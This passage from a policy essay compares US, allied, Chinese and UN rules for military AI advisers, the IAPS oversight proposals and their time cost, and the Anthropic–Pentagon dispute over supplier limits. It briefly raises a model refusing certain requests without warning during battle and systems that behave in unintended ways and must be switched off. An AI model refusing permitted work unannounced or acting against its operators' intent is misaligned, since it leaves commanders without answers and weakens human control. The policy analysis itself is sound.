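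These rules match several of the requirements for a headquarters, but they were written mainly for weapons. A record of target selection is directly useful for checking nominations, but it would be less useful for checking a plan to cross upstream, where the important choices concern routes, timing and acceptable losses.

The House version defers more to the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, and that it includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. A Senate vote to open debate had failed eight days earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

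On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong limits. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon was still planning talks with Congress at the end of November about powers for its proposed drone command, and was also planning for the possibility that no legislation would pass. The AI rules in the two drafts are not binding until both chambers agree on one text and the president signs it.

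Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. Her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026) says it would ban autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation, AI surveillance of Americans and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. The bill's own wording, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, is softer on weapons. It forbids such killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", and an officer can supervise a weapon without authorising each shot. The defence secretary could also grant a short waiver, according to the campaign site Modern Action. In June, Slotkin expected her bill to go into the Senate draft, as NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported, but the committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

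Two other bills come closer to addressing AI advice. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would set out a clear chain of human accountability for battlefield AI, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). A House bill from July would require commanders, for five years after it became law, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026).

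The House bill's simple rule would end the habit of checking one machine against another, but a source without AI can also be wrong. The entry that listed the Minab school as a military site was in an ordinary database, and a commander who checked a nomination against it would have found a match. The rule would do more good if it also set a maximum age for the second source.

### Other governments and the United Nations

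The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty governments have endorsed it. It isn't legally binding. It covers military AI in general, so it applies to AI advisers that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Endorsing states say they will train personnel to understand a system's limits, keep documentation that their own defence staff can audit, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Kahn notes that it also mentions automation bias, which few earlier rules on weapons did.

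UN work on military AI has mostly concerned weapons. Governments negotiate on autonomous weapons in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's draft mentions automation bias. Because the group works by consensus, a single state can block a text. In December 2024 a General Assembly resolution opened a wider discussion of military AI, including decision support, but resolutions of this kind create no duties for a commander.

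Britain and NATO have broad principles that apply to AI advisers as well as weapons. NATO's 2021 strategy calls for clear human responsibility, traceable systems and the ability to disengage them. The British defence ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI also require its main organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. An inquiry could question that officer about how the organisation uses AI, though probably not about a particular plan.

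China's 2021 position paper on military AI said that weapon systems should stay under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. Like the American directive, it covered weapons more fully than advice to commanders. It also gives outsiders no way to check what happens in a Chinese headquarters, and they cannot check most American and British practice either.

### The IAPS recommendations and the cost in speed

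In a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways first recommend extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. A specific person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. The Pentagon would keep logs and readable reasoning, and lawyers would review these systems as they review new weapons.

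The memo also calls for more money for testing, including before the assessment framework that Congress ordered is ready, and for protection against tampering. It suggests a trial of a secure data centre for running and adjusting models, and realistic "military ranges" where testers could see whether a system departs from its operators' intent under time pressure. Suppliers would have to declare what they can't explain about their models. Operators, commanders and technical staff would learn how the systems fail.

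The White House memorandum already orders some of this, such as a training curriculum and a plan that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It contains no equivalent of the accountability proposals, which would depend on the new directive.

The objection to this oversight is that an army that reviews more will act more slowly, and may lose to one that doesn't. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The White House memorandum says that "undue bureaucracy" slowed the adoption of AI.

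The objection is strong against one of the IAPS proposals. If officers review each target at four stages, for ten minutes each time, 5,000 targets a day would need 200,000 minutes of review, or about 278 officers on 12-hour shifts. A headquarters with 20 officers would either stop using most of the nominations or barely review them. Sorting targets by the harm a mistake would do, and fully reviewing only those where it would do the most, would keep much of the benefit in a fraction of the time.

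The other steps take little time when the decision is due. The headquarters names the responsible officer beforehand, the software writes most of the log, and the sampling happens afterwards. Signing and giving a reason might take five minutes of the six hours before the assault on the bridge. Five minutes would be too long if an enemy rocket launcher were about to fire, but a commander can approve strikes on such launchers in advance and complete the record later.

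Oversight can also save time. A staff that has checked samples of the advice knows which kinds are usually right and can check those lightly, while a staff without samples must either check everything or trust everything. Nobody has published a trial measuring how much these requirements slow a headquarters or how many errors they prevent, so both sides are relying on judgement. The IAPS memo takes its examples of technical failures largely from experiments, not from records of advisers in use.

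### Whether the supplier may set limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the further question of whether a model's maker may restrict how armed forces use it. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contract limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued over the designation, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*.

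The White House memorandum followed in June. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as ending contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text is a little narrower, because it applies to companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy and allows exceptions of up to a year.

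The government argues that elected officials and commanders, unlike a software company, answer for a war. A supplier that could switch off an adviser mid-crossing would also have a power over the brigade that no enemy has. The case for the supplier is that it may know better than its customer where the model fails, and that the law gives little guidance on whether a model is reliable enough for a task.

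Commanders need to know about a limit in advance. The staff can plan around a contract that rules out some uses, even if it is inconvenient. A remote switch, or a model that refuses certain requests without warning, can leave them without an answer during a battle. The memorandum's ban on unapproved changes addresses that danger, whichever side is right about contracts.

It could also discourage suppliers from admitting faults. A company that fears for its contract may hesitate to report that its model handles casualty estimates badly, much as an officer hesitates to put dissent on file. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by requiring suppliers to report known weaknesses to the officers who use the system, and by promising not to treat such reports as attempts to restrict the system's use.
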